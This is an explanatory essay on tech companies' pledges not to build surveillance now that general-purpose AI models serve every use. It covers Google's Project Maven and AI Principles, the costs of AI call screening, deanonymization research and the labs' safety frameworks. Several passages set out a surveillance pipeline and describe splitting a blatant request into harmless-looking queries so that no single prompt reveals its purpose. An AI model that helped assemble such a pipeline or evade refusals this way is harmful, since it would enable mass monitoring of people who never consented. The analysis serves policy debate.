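# Promises not to build surveillance, when one AI model serves every use

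## What does a promise not to build surveillance cover, and what is a general-purpose model?

Several large technology companies have promised not to make surveillance tools, not to sell them to certain buyers, or not to let customers use their products to spy on people. Such promises were simpler when an AI product did one job. The companies now sell general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which a company (or "lab") trains once and customers then use for many unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software or describing photographs. A lab can keep the letter of the promise "we won't build surveillance" while someone else's surveillance system runs on its model.

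US immigration enforcement provides a small example. In its public inventory of AI systems, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists a tool that summarises tips from the public and suggests a category of case for each one. The tool, sold by the data company Palantir, writes the summaries using a commercially available large language model, a general-purpose model that works mainly with text, with no further training on the agency's data. In another entry, DHS describes a Palantir system that uses such models to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants for deportation officers, who check the output before they act. FedScoop gives that system's full name as "Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement".

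People can reasonably disagree about whether sorting tips is surveillance; Tech Policy Press lists it alongside a face-recognition app that agents use in raids. If it is, whether the lab behind the model broke a promise depends on what it promised, because the lab designed no surveillance tool and its model reached the agency inside another company's product.

### Three promises

"We won't build surveillance" can stand for any of these commitments:

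- A design promise: the company will not make the application. Its own engineers break it if they write a system for tracking people, or adapt a model so that it picks out faces in a crowd. A customer who builds the same thing alone, out of the company's ordinary products, leaves this promise intact.
- A supply promise: the company will not provide a product to a certain buyer, or for a certain purpose. A sale breaks it, even if the product is years old and nobody changed a line of code for the buyer. Sales through a middleman are the awkward case, and there everything hangs on the wording.
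- A use promise: the company will not let customers put its products to that use. Now somebody else's conduct can break it. On a strict reading, one customer's secret spying is enough. On a lenient one, the company has to learn of the spying and leave the account open.

Design and supply promises are about the company's own conduct, and "build pledge" will mean either one. A use promise is normally a usage policy, the terms that bar customers from certain uses.

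In practice, a company knows what its engineers make and, mostly, whom it bills, but it knows far less about what customers do with its products. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and in September 2025 it cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud services under those terms. But it opened the inquiry that led to the cutoff only after the Guardian had reported that Microsoft's cloud held phone-call data from large-scale surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

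### Face recognition, a product with one job

A face-recognition service compares a picture of a face with a database of faces and reports likely matches. A company worried about surveillance can stop making this product or restrict who can buy it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced decisions of this kind.

IBM went furthest. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" face-recognition or analysis software and that it opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance, Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*. (Krishna used "general purpose" in a much narrower sense than the one above, since the software only handled faces.) According to Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer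 offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology, so it made a design promise as well as a supply promise.

Amazon promised only a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition service. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children kept their access. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had not been selling its technology to police and had no plans to until there was a national law, Michigan Public (2020) reported.

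Amazon's version of the promise already has a weakness, which is that it restricts who can buy the software rather than what the software does. Amazon could not restrict the function, because matching a missing child's face and matching a protester's face are the same operation. Restricting the buyer works tolerably well for a product like Rekognition, because a police department is fairly easy to recognise as a customer and wants the service for an obvious reason.

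### How customers reach a general-purpose model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the lab's computers repeatedly adjust the weights using enormous quantities of text, and often images, until the outputs are good. The lab does this once, at great expense. The finished model can then handle requests that nobody at the lab listed in advance, and customers can access it in several ways.

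Labs most commonly give customers access to a model through an API (application programming interface). BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* defines APIs as "software-based rules that let computer programs communicate". The model stays on the lab's computers, and the customer's software sends it requests and receives answers.

A customer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A model that describes aerial photographs in general terms might, after training on a few thousand labelled pictures, identify types of vehicle quite reliably. It is then hard to say who designed the result, because the lab made nearly all of it but the customer chose its purpose.

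Cloud companies also resell models. The customer's contract may then be with the cloud company, and the lab may never learn the customer's name. Some labs publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is called releasing "open weights". Whoever downloads them runs the model on their own machines, so the lab can't see how the model is used or take it back.

A design promise is almost unaffected by fine-tuning, resale or downloadable weights, as long as the lab's own staff don't do the fine-tuning. A supply promise is weaker when the lab sells through a reseller, and it means very little for weights that anyone can download. A use promise depends on the lab finding out what customers do, which is possible in principle with an API but nearly impossible once customers have downloaded the model.

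### Google and Project Maven

Google's promise is the best known of these, and Google made it before general-purpose models were on the market. It began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in April 2017 to sort through more drone video than human analysts could watch, using machine learning. Conger and Cameron revealed Google's part in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. They reported that the software was to detect objects in as many as 38 categories, and that it let the military track individuals as they came and went.

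Google's first defence was that it had supplied only general tools. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, for "non-offensive uses only". EFF, a digital-rights group, doubted this. Based on a letter signed by Google employees, it argued that the dispute was about more than a regular cloud account, since Google seemed to be lending its expertise and engineers. Internal emails later confirmed that the work was custom surveillance. Google had reportedly pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let a user click on a building to see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles, people and crowds across a city in near-real time. Quartz put the contract at $15 million or more, compared with the $9 million originally reported.

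According to CNN (2025), about a dozen employees resigned in protest, and more than 4,000 signed a petition asking Google to permanently rule out "warfare technology" for itself and its contractors. On June 1, 2018, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

Six days later Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would "not design or deploy": technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons; tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms"; and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) pointed out at the time that Google had not specified the norms.

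In 2018 Google made an unconditional promise about what it would design, but it promised only to "work to limit" harmful or abusive applications by customers. Kelleher noted that this wording was weaker than Google's earlier guidelines, and that Google had reportedly changed it because it could not control every use of its AI.

For technology with several possible uses, Google set out four factors to weigh:

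- the primary purpose and likely use, including how adaptable the technology is to a harmful use;
- whether the technology is unique or generally available;
- the scale of its impact;
- the nature of Google's involvement: "general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions".

These factors mostly favor a modern general-purpose model. Its primary purpose is harmless, rivals sell something similar, and Google's involvement is the most distant kind listed. Its adaptability and scale count against it, but the same is true of every such model, so they give a reviewer no reason to accept one customer and reject another.

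The principles restrained Google for a while. In 2018 it dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. But the limits of the promise soon showed. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, wrote that the company taking over Maven would use "off-the-shelf" Google cloud computing for some of the work. Google's internal ethics review had approved this arrangement, under which Google would keep supplying Maven after it had stopped designing for it.

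By the end of 2023, Google was reviewing all its generative AI projects against the principles. It carried out more than 500 reviews that year, with surveillance and biometrics among the areas given particular attention. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the list unchanged, with a warning that it "may evolve". Most of these reviews concerned Google's own products and features during development, not what customers did with the finished products.

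An allegation about July 2024 shows the gap between promising not to build surveillance tools and supplying a general-purpose model that customers can use for surveillance. According to documents in a whistleblower complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which The Washington Post reviewed, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help because its general-purpose model, Gemini, sometimes failed to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Staff reportedly made suggestions and ran internal tests. The complaint ties the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence of a link. Google denies any breach. It says it gave standard help-desk information to an account that spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful usage".

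The spending argument is weaker than it sounds. The Post found that Google charges 15 cents a minute to track objects in video, after 1,000 free minutes, so $200 buys another 22 hours of footage. That price is for a separate video service, so it is only a rough guide to what Gemini would have cost. The comparison with Maven is more informative. In 2018, finding objects in drone video took a Pentagon contract and Google's engineers. Six years later, if the documents are right, a customer could attempt it with an ordinary account and a support ticket. Google designed nothing for the purpose, and the 2018 wording doesn't settle whether it did "deploy" AI for surveillance.

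### The removal of the list

On February 4, 2025, Google took the list down. In the accompanying post, Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, wrote that AI "has become a general-purpose technology", as pervasive as mobile phones, and that democracies should lead its development. They said Google would still weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on general-purpose, widely available technology, which was one of the four factors published with the list in 2018. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the list's removal. Three US senators raised this omission in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025).

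Hassabis argued that the list was out of date. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Google's values had not changed, but that there were now "tons of models available" and much of the technology was a commodity. In an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he distinguished open models from bespoke work. Once a model is open, he said, "the whole world can use it for anything", but for bespoke work Google would choose areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity. Google seems to act on this distinction. According to Tom's Hardware, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Two months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

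Critics thought Google had put business ahead of its principles. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) calls the change a broken promise and urges Google to put preventing harm ahead of profit. Human Rights Watch (2025) expected a race to the bottom. A commentator in Open Magazine called the reason "obviously commercial", because keeping the old principles would have shut Google out of the defence market. The timing added to the suspicion. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the revision came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

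The timing is weak evidence of Google's motive. Critics have a stronger argument in what Google deleted. The spread of general-purpose models makes it hard to promise anything about customers' uses, but Google had never promised much about those. It can still refuse a contract for a custom tool that watches a city. Google could therefore have kept its promise about what it designs and said openly that the promise did not cover what customers do with Gemini. Hassabis also argued that democratic values are under threat and Google has a duty to help. That may be a good case for doing more government work, but it has no bearing on whether Google could have kept the list. The admission that the list no longer fitted is probably sincere, but it explains only part of the removal.

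Generality also doesn't obviously justify looser limits. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who, after the 2026 Pentagon agreement, saw "huge risks" in it because Google's models are general-purpose and nobody had trained or evaluated them specifically for such work.

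## How can one model do both office work and surveillance?

Suppose an intelligence agency can tap a city's phone network and wants to know which of a million daily calls an officer should review. It needs a system that can do roughly eight tasks, and companies, hospitals and newsrooms already pay for nearly all of them.

1. Collection. The agency copies calls off the network and stores each one with the two phone numbers, the time and a rough location. Call centres record calls too, usually after telling the caller. A language model has no part in this step.
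2. Transcription. Software turns the sound into text and marks who spoke when. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), the company's new speech model covers 65 languages and gets through an hour of audio in under six seconds. Customers can load up to 10,000 terms for the model to listen out for. Microsoft suggests medicines, stock tickers and, for broadcasters, the names of people and places. A list of suspects would load just as easily.
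3. Translation. Hospitals need it for patients and newsrooms for foreign broadcasts.
4. Extraction. The model picks names, addresses and dates out of running text and puts them into the fields of a database. A hospital can do this with the drugs and doses in doctors' notes, and DHS does it with the addresses in rap sheets.
5. Linking. One man may turn up as a phone number, a nickname and a cousin's remark about "the one with the garage". Software compares such records and scores how likely they are to belong to the same person. Banks do this to catch a fraudster who opens accounts under several spellings, and hospitals do it to merge duplicate patient files.
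6. Search. Older systems matched words. A language model can turn each transcript into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for people planning to leave the country can then find a call about selling the car and packing. Reporters search leaked documents this way.
7. Summary. Months of one person's calls become a page, much as a patient's history does for a new doctor.
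8. Flagging. The model gives each call a score or a label, and officers look at the top of the pile. Banks flag odd payments. Microsoft's suggestions for call centres include spotting "escalation triggers", the moments when a call ought to go to a supervisor.

In this system, only taking the calls without permission and acting on the flagged ones are specific to spying. For most of the steps in between, the agency once needed separate programs, often one per language, and engineers to tune them. Now a single general-purpose model can translate, extract, summarise and flag, and help with linking and search, and the customer changes only the written instructions. Somebody still has to write the code that connects the steps, but that is an ordinary software project. A lab that keeps a design promise can decline to write this code, but its refusal will hardly hinder the agency.

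### From research papers to surveillance patents

The overlap is older than general-purpose models. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; later published in *Nature*, 2025) documented it in computer vision, the branch of AI that works with images, by tracing research papers to the patents that cite them. The study covered more than 19,000 papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents.

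Six of the researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and noted what kind of data each technology took in. 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents used data about people. 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents specifically used data about people's bodies or body parts, such as faces. One paper and one patent dealt only with things unrelated to humans.

For the full collection, the researchers searched the patents for words that suggest surveillance. Half of the patent-cited papers from the 1990s were cited by at least one surveillance patent, as were 79% of those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold. They included papers from subfields with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics.

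The word search is the weak part of the study. A patent counts if it contains a single word from a list that includes "prison" and "license plate" but also "office", "hand", "purchase" and "recommend". A patent for a shopping app would qualify, and the phrase "on the other hand" might be enough for a match. The researchers inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store". They also think their counts are too low, partly because they could search only the abstracts of some patents. Still, 79% is probably better read as the share of papers that contributed to technology dealing with people and their surroundings, a much broader category than what most readers would call surveillance. The close reading is stronger evidence, although it is also somewhat broad, since it counts pictures of offices and roads as human data.

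Even after that discount, general research supplied methods for watching people, sometimes under bland names. Kalluri and colleagues found papers that described their task only as detecting "objects", although their figures or datasets showed that these included people. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and found that 44% had military or surveillance ties. About 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. The 44% includes conglomerates even if such work is a small part of their business, so it is better evidence about who funds the field than about how any particular paper was used.

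General-purpose models have shortened the route from a general skill to a particular use. Kalluri and colleagues use an estimate of three to four years between a paper and a patent that builds on it, and a patent is not yet a product. A customer with a general-purpose model can adapt it to a particular use by writing a paragraph of instructions.

### The price of reading a million calls

If each of the agency's million daily calls lasts three minutes and people speak 150 words a minute, each call contains 450 words, or about 600 tokens (the word fragments labs use to measure and charge for text). A day's calls would total 50,000 hours of audio and 600 million tokens.

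Microsoft charges $0.10 to transcribe an hour of audio. For reading the transcripts, the table uses the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI sells for jobs such as summarising and extraction. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). The table assumes that each request carries 200 tokens of instructions and each answer is a 50-token note. For human listeners, it uses the pay of US customer service representatives, who also spend their days on the phone. They earn a mean of $46,590 a year, or about $22.40 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*.

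| Item | Amount per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 50,000 hours | $5,000 |
| Transcripts sent to the model | 600 million tokens | $60 |
| Instructions sent with them | 200 million tokens | $20 |
| Notes that come back | 50 million tokens | $25 |
| Human listeners instead | 50,000 hours | about $1,120,000 |

People cost about 220 times as much as the software. The agency would also need 6,250 of them working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, and all of them would have to keep the work secret. Giving them transcripts would help somewhat, because people read faster than they talk, but at 250 words a minute wages would still come to about $670,000.

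An intelligence agency is unlikely to send intercepted calls to a public API, so these list prices are only a proxy for what it would pay to run a similar model on computers it trusts. Even with GPT-6 Sol, which costs twenty times as much as Luna, the reading would cost about $2,100 a day. Prices have also been falling fast. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that Luna's previous version cost $1 per million input tokens at the end of June 2026 and $0.20 by the end of July. At the June price, the $60 item in the table would have been $600. Franzen lists models from Meta, Xiaomi and DeepSeek at $0.10 to $0.15, so one lab's refusal to sell would not change the cost much.

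A model that can read everything may still read some of it badly. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, a US civil-liberties group, cites a test of a security product built on a general model for images and text, in which some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". At this scale, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If 100 of the million calls matter, and the model catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest, officers get about 10,000 calls to check, and fewer than one in a hundred is worth their time. Checking them all takes about 500 hours and costs roughly $11,000, which is more than the software costs but only about 1% of the cost of listening to everything. The false alarms are a much more serious problem for the people on those calls than for the agency.

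The expense of reviewing records used to protect people. Agencies could collect more than their staff could go through, as the Pentagon did with its drone video before Project Maven. Someone whose calls sat in an archive was fairly safe unless somebody had a reason to spend hours on them. No law gave people this protection, so it can disappear without any change in the law. Once the transcripts exist, Luna reads each call for about a hundredth of a cent. The agency could check a whole year of calls against a new question for around $38,000, and do it again whenever the government wants to target different people. Limits on collecting new data would not protect people whose records the agency already has.

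### Two identical requests

A phone company's complaints department sends a model the transcript of a call and asks it to summarise the call in two sentences, list every person, place and date, and mark it urgent if the caller is angry and plans to act. The department wants to ring customers back before they cancel. An intelligence agency sends a transcript with identical instructions because it wants to know who might attend a demonstration.

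The second request is surveillance because of how the sender got the recording, whose conversation it is, what power the sender has over them, and what happens to a person whose call is marked urgent. That may be a discount for the phone company's customer or a police visit for the agency's target. The request includes none of this information. The transcript may offer a hint if it records a private conversation rather than a complaint, but courts and oral historians also have lawful transcripts of private talk. The sender could describe its business in the instructions, but it could also leave things out or lie.

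In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about misuse in general. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a lab that wanted to rule out phishing emails would have to stop its model from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that engineers in older fields already assess safety for a particular use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads, at certain speed limits and in certain weather, whereas safety work on large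 language models typically doesn't consider the application.

Surveillance fits the argument even better than phishing, because a phishing email is part of a deception, while the agency's summary is accurate. Every improvement that helps the complaints department also helps the agency.

The remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor propose fits surveillance much less well. They would stop phishing with email scanners and lists of bad websites, which work because the attack has to reach the victim's inbox. The results of surveillance stay inside the agency, so the person being watched receives nothing to scan. Encryption can keep an agency from understanding the calls it intercepts, but it can't protect recordings that the agency can already play.

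### Requests that reveal their purpose

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and that the right level has to be judged case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whoever asks for them, so a lab should train its models to refuse to produce them.

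A few surveillance requests come close to that. A customer might ask a model to rank the residents of a district by disloyalty to the government, to guess from names and photographs which of them belong to a religious minority, or to write a phone app that reports the phone owner's movements and hides its own icon. A call centre is unlikely to need any of these. Other requests look harmful but can have legitimate uses. A stalker or a secret police force could use a list of everywhere a named man went last month, but so could a reporter investigating a general accused of war crimes, or a lawyer trying to establish the man's alibi.

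Identifying a stranger from a photograph falls somewhere in between. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but they withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model has no way to determine whether the subject consented. They still think a lab can sensibly refuse all sexual images, because refusing the innocent requests does little harm, while refusing every email would be absurd. By the same reasoning, a lab could stop its model from naming private people in photographs, though this would make the model less useful to picture editors and blind users, but it could not stop the model from summarising phone calls. How much a lab can refuse therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary work looks the same, and most of the steps between the phone tap and the flagged call look the same as a great deal of ordinary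 work.

The agency can also disguise a blatant request, such as ranking callers by disloyalty, by splitting it up. For each of a million calls, it can ask the model whether the call mentions the president and in what tone, as a polling firm might. It can then rank the callers itself by adding up each caller's answers in a spreadsheet, so no request to the model mentions the ranking.

Splitting a job into separate requests gets harder as the customer hands over more of it to the model. A model working as an agent on a long task, with access to the customer's files, may come across folder names and earlier results that make the purpose fairly obvious, so the argument that it lacks context is weaker than it is for single requests. That argument is also weaker for human reviewers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, hundreds of requests from one account are far easier to judge than one.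 Very few kinds of customer have a million private calls a day to summarise, so a reviewer at the lab who could see that traffic would probably want to find out what kind of customer was sending it.

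## Can capability tests show that a model is suited to surveillance?

A capability test can show only that a model does surveillance work well and cheaply. It can't pick out models suited to surveillance, because a model that is good at office work would get the same result. A test that could pick them out would give a lab an early warning. Labs already test models before release to find out whether they could help someone do serious damage, whereas a reviewer who watches a customer's traffic can act only once the model is on sale.

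### How a dual-use evaluation works

A dual-use capability evaluation measures how much a model would help with a harmful task when the skills involved also have good uses. It has four parts, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives an example of each from its work on biological weapons:

- A task set. Specialists write tests for five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.
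- A baseline. OpenAI asks what a person with basic technical training could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.
- A measure of what the model adds to that. Reciting a textbook adds little, because the novice could have read the textbook.
- A threshold. At the level OpenAI calls "High", the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has promised not to release such a model until it has adequate safeguards against misuse.

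The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it their best tools, to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Capability thresholds can lead a company to delay its own work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity. The company then monitored every use of Astra with tools and kept many jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It released the model in September with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

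### Why surveillance is a poor fit

Few people need to make a dangerous pathogen at work, so an AI lab can block help with it while inconveniencing few ordinary customers. Few people have the skill, either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon of this kind. The policy describes their expertise as the main barrier, so a model that supplies it expands what an attacker can do.

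Plenty of people can summarise a phone call, so the barrier for the agency with a million calls was the cost of paying enough of them. If a lab set a threshold for transcribing or summarising, every serious model on the market would already exceed it, and the safeguards would apply mostly to hospitals and call centres.

Cybersecurity complicates this argument. Finding flaws in software is everyday work for security teams, yet OpenAI has thresholds for it. A model can reach the High level by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. So a lab can set a threshold for a harmful job made up of ordinary skills, provided it tests the complete job. This is workable for a break-in because testers can tell whether the model got into the system. A surveillance job produces an accurate list of who said what to whom, but a bank's fraud department wants the same kind of list, so the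 result doesn't distinguish surveillance from legitimate work.

### Experiments on traits, names and places

Privacy researchers have run the experiments that come closest to a surveillance evaluation. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether language models could infer facts such as a writer's location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. At best, the model's first guess was right 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. Using models cost about a hundredth as much as using people and took 1/240 of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but models were already much cheaper than people three years ago.

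Knowing that an anonymous writer is a well-paid man in Leeds narrows the search but doesn't identify him. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and the agent then tried to work out who each person was. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers estimate that the same search could take a human investigator hours.

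Their next experiment ran in the other direction and on a larger scale. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, software looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. It worked in four steps:

1. A model condensed each user's posts into a short biography.
2. The software turned the biographies into lists of numbers and found the 100 most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picked the likeliest candidate, or none.
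4. A stronger model checked the choice and stated how confident it was.

The researchers could decide how many mistakes to accept by keeping only the confident matches. The table shows the share of people found when 90% or 99% of the matches were right.

| Method | Found, with 90% of matches right | Found, with 99% of matches right |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone (steps 1 and 2) | 26.3% | 4.4% |
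| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The older method adapts one that researchers had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. It needs information sorted into categories, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and forum posts aren't organized that way.

The jump from 4.4% to 45.1% is the most useful result here for anyone designing an evaluation, because a lab that tested only the similarity search would have badly underestimated the system. The parts also came from different companies. Google's software turned the biographies into numbers, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast picked the candidate, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked it. None of the three companies would have seen the complete system by testing its own model. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking such attacks, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking.

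The researchers acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying very hard to hide, so the share found is probably higher than it would be for people who are. A smaller test used more realistic data, from interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right but could not fully verify them.

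They also split individual Reddit users' histories into two artificial accounts and tried to match the halves. With 99% of its matches correct, the system found about a third of users from comments written at least a year apart, but only 2.8% from their opinions of films alone. The system's success evidently depends heavily on how much people reveal.

In all the matching experiments so far, everyone the software looked for really did have an account in the pool. An agency trawling a forum for suspects would mostly be looking for people who weren't there. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision, the share of matches that are right:

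precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people sought who have an account in the pool. Of those who do, the system matches a share T to the right account and a share M to the wrong one. It also matches a share F of the people without an account to someone else's. When π is small, the number of wrong matches depends mostly on F, because most of the people sought have no account.

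The researchers calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, the system could find 9% of such people with 90% of its matches right. That requires F to be no more than about one in a million, but they measured it on only 5,000 people without accounts. If F were actually one in 10,000, the system would still often make no false matches in a sample that small, but fewer than one in ten of its matches would be right in the population they describe. They rightly call their conclusion only a conjecture. For an agency, the uncertainty about F is probably the biggest gap in the evidence, because each false match puts someone wrongly under suspicion.

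The evidence on photographs supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all the general models it tested could locate photographs with some accuracy. They did best on pictures like those people post on social media and did poorly on less distinctive scenes. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model located privacy-sensitive photos far more accurately than non-experts did.

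Comparisons with specialised software are harder to interpret, because the standard tests make that software look better than it is. *Where or Who?* (2026) shows that the rankings partly reflect who took a photo. Specialised methods learn from collections that include other pictures by the photographers whose work appears in the test. If someone has posted forty pictures of one village, software that recognises the photographer's habits has a good chance of locating another. The researchers removed those photographers' other pictures and, as a control, removed the same number of pictures at random. They conclude that the usual rankings understate the privacy risk from general models relative to specialised ones. A lab that used those rankings as its baseline would therefore underestimate what its own model adds.

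### What the labs' safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. None of the frameworks has a threshold for surveillance, and only Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one for manipulating people.

| Framework | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that speeds up AI research |
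| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and models that act against their developers' intentions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research |

We have to infer the labs' reasons from their general rules about what belongs in a framework. OpenAI tracks a capability if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Net new" means that nobody could have achieved the outcome at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021. Cheap mass surveillance arguably meets this criterion. It less clearly meets the one for severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government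 that reads everyone's messages may frighten millions of people into silence without causing either. If it goes on to imprison and kill people, the model is one cause among many, and the harm may build up over years.

OpenAI made a similar judgement about persuasion, which it dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risks didn't meet its criteria. It kept its rules against political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. A year later, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The announcement named "harmful manipulation" as one of the areas, but did not name surveillance. Regulation may therefore be a more promising way to get surveillance into these documents than appealing to the labs' own criteria. OpenAI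 said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it described concern the monitoring, alignment and security of its models.

Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. AI surveillance might well be catastrophic if it could make a dictatorship permanent, but Anthropic has no threshold for it. Google DeepMind chose the areas where it thinks severe risks are most likely to arise, and says it is still looking for others. It leaves the remaining risks to Google's wider practices under the AI Principles, from which Google removed the surveillance clause in 2025.

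Leaving surveillance out of these frameworks is defensible. A threshold marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without new safeguards, and it is hard to say how good a model's summaries must be before they are too dangerous. But this means a lab can complete every test in its framework without learning how much its new model helps people who spy on others.

### Measuring the cost of watching one person

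The cost part of OpenAI's "net new" criterion suggests a better test, which would measure a whole surveillance system's cost per person monitored, with and without the model.

Testers could record phone calls between paid volunteers, some of whom would follow a script about planning a protest. One team would search the recordings for the planners using staff and older software, another would use the best models already on sale, and a third would use the new model. Every team would have to find the same share of the planners and wrongly accuse no more than a set number of other people. The testers would then divide each team's total cost for computing, engineers and checking the results by the number of people monitored.

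As a rough estimate, suppose 500,000 people make the agency's million daily calls. At the same wages and prices as before, paying staff to listen to every call costs $2.24 per caller per day. Using a small general-purpose model costs about $16,000 a day, leaving out the engineers. Two-thirds of that pays people to check the flagged calls, and only about $100 pays for the model. The total is about 3 cents per caller, a seventieth of the cost of having staff listen.

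The test could show how much a particular release changes. A new model at half the price would save this agency only about $50 a day, while a model at the old price that raised half as many false alarms would save around $5,500, a third of the total. A similar test could also have checked Google's defence that a customer spending a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI could not have made "meaningful" use of it.

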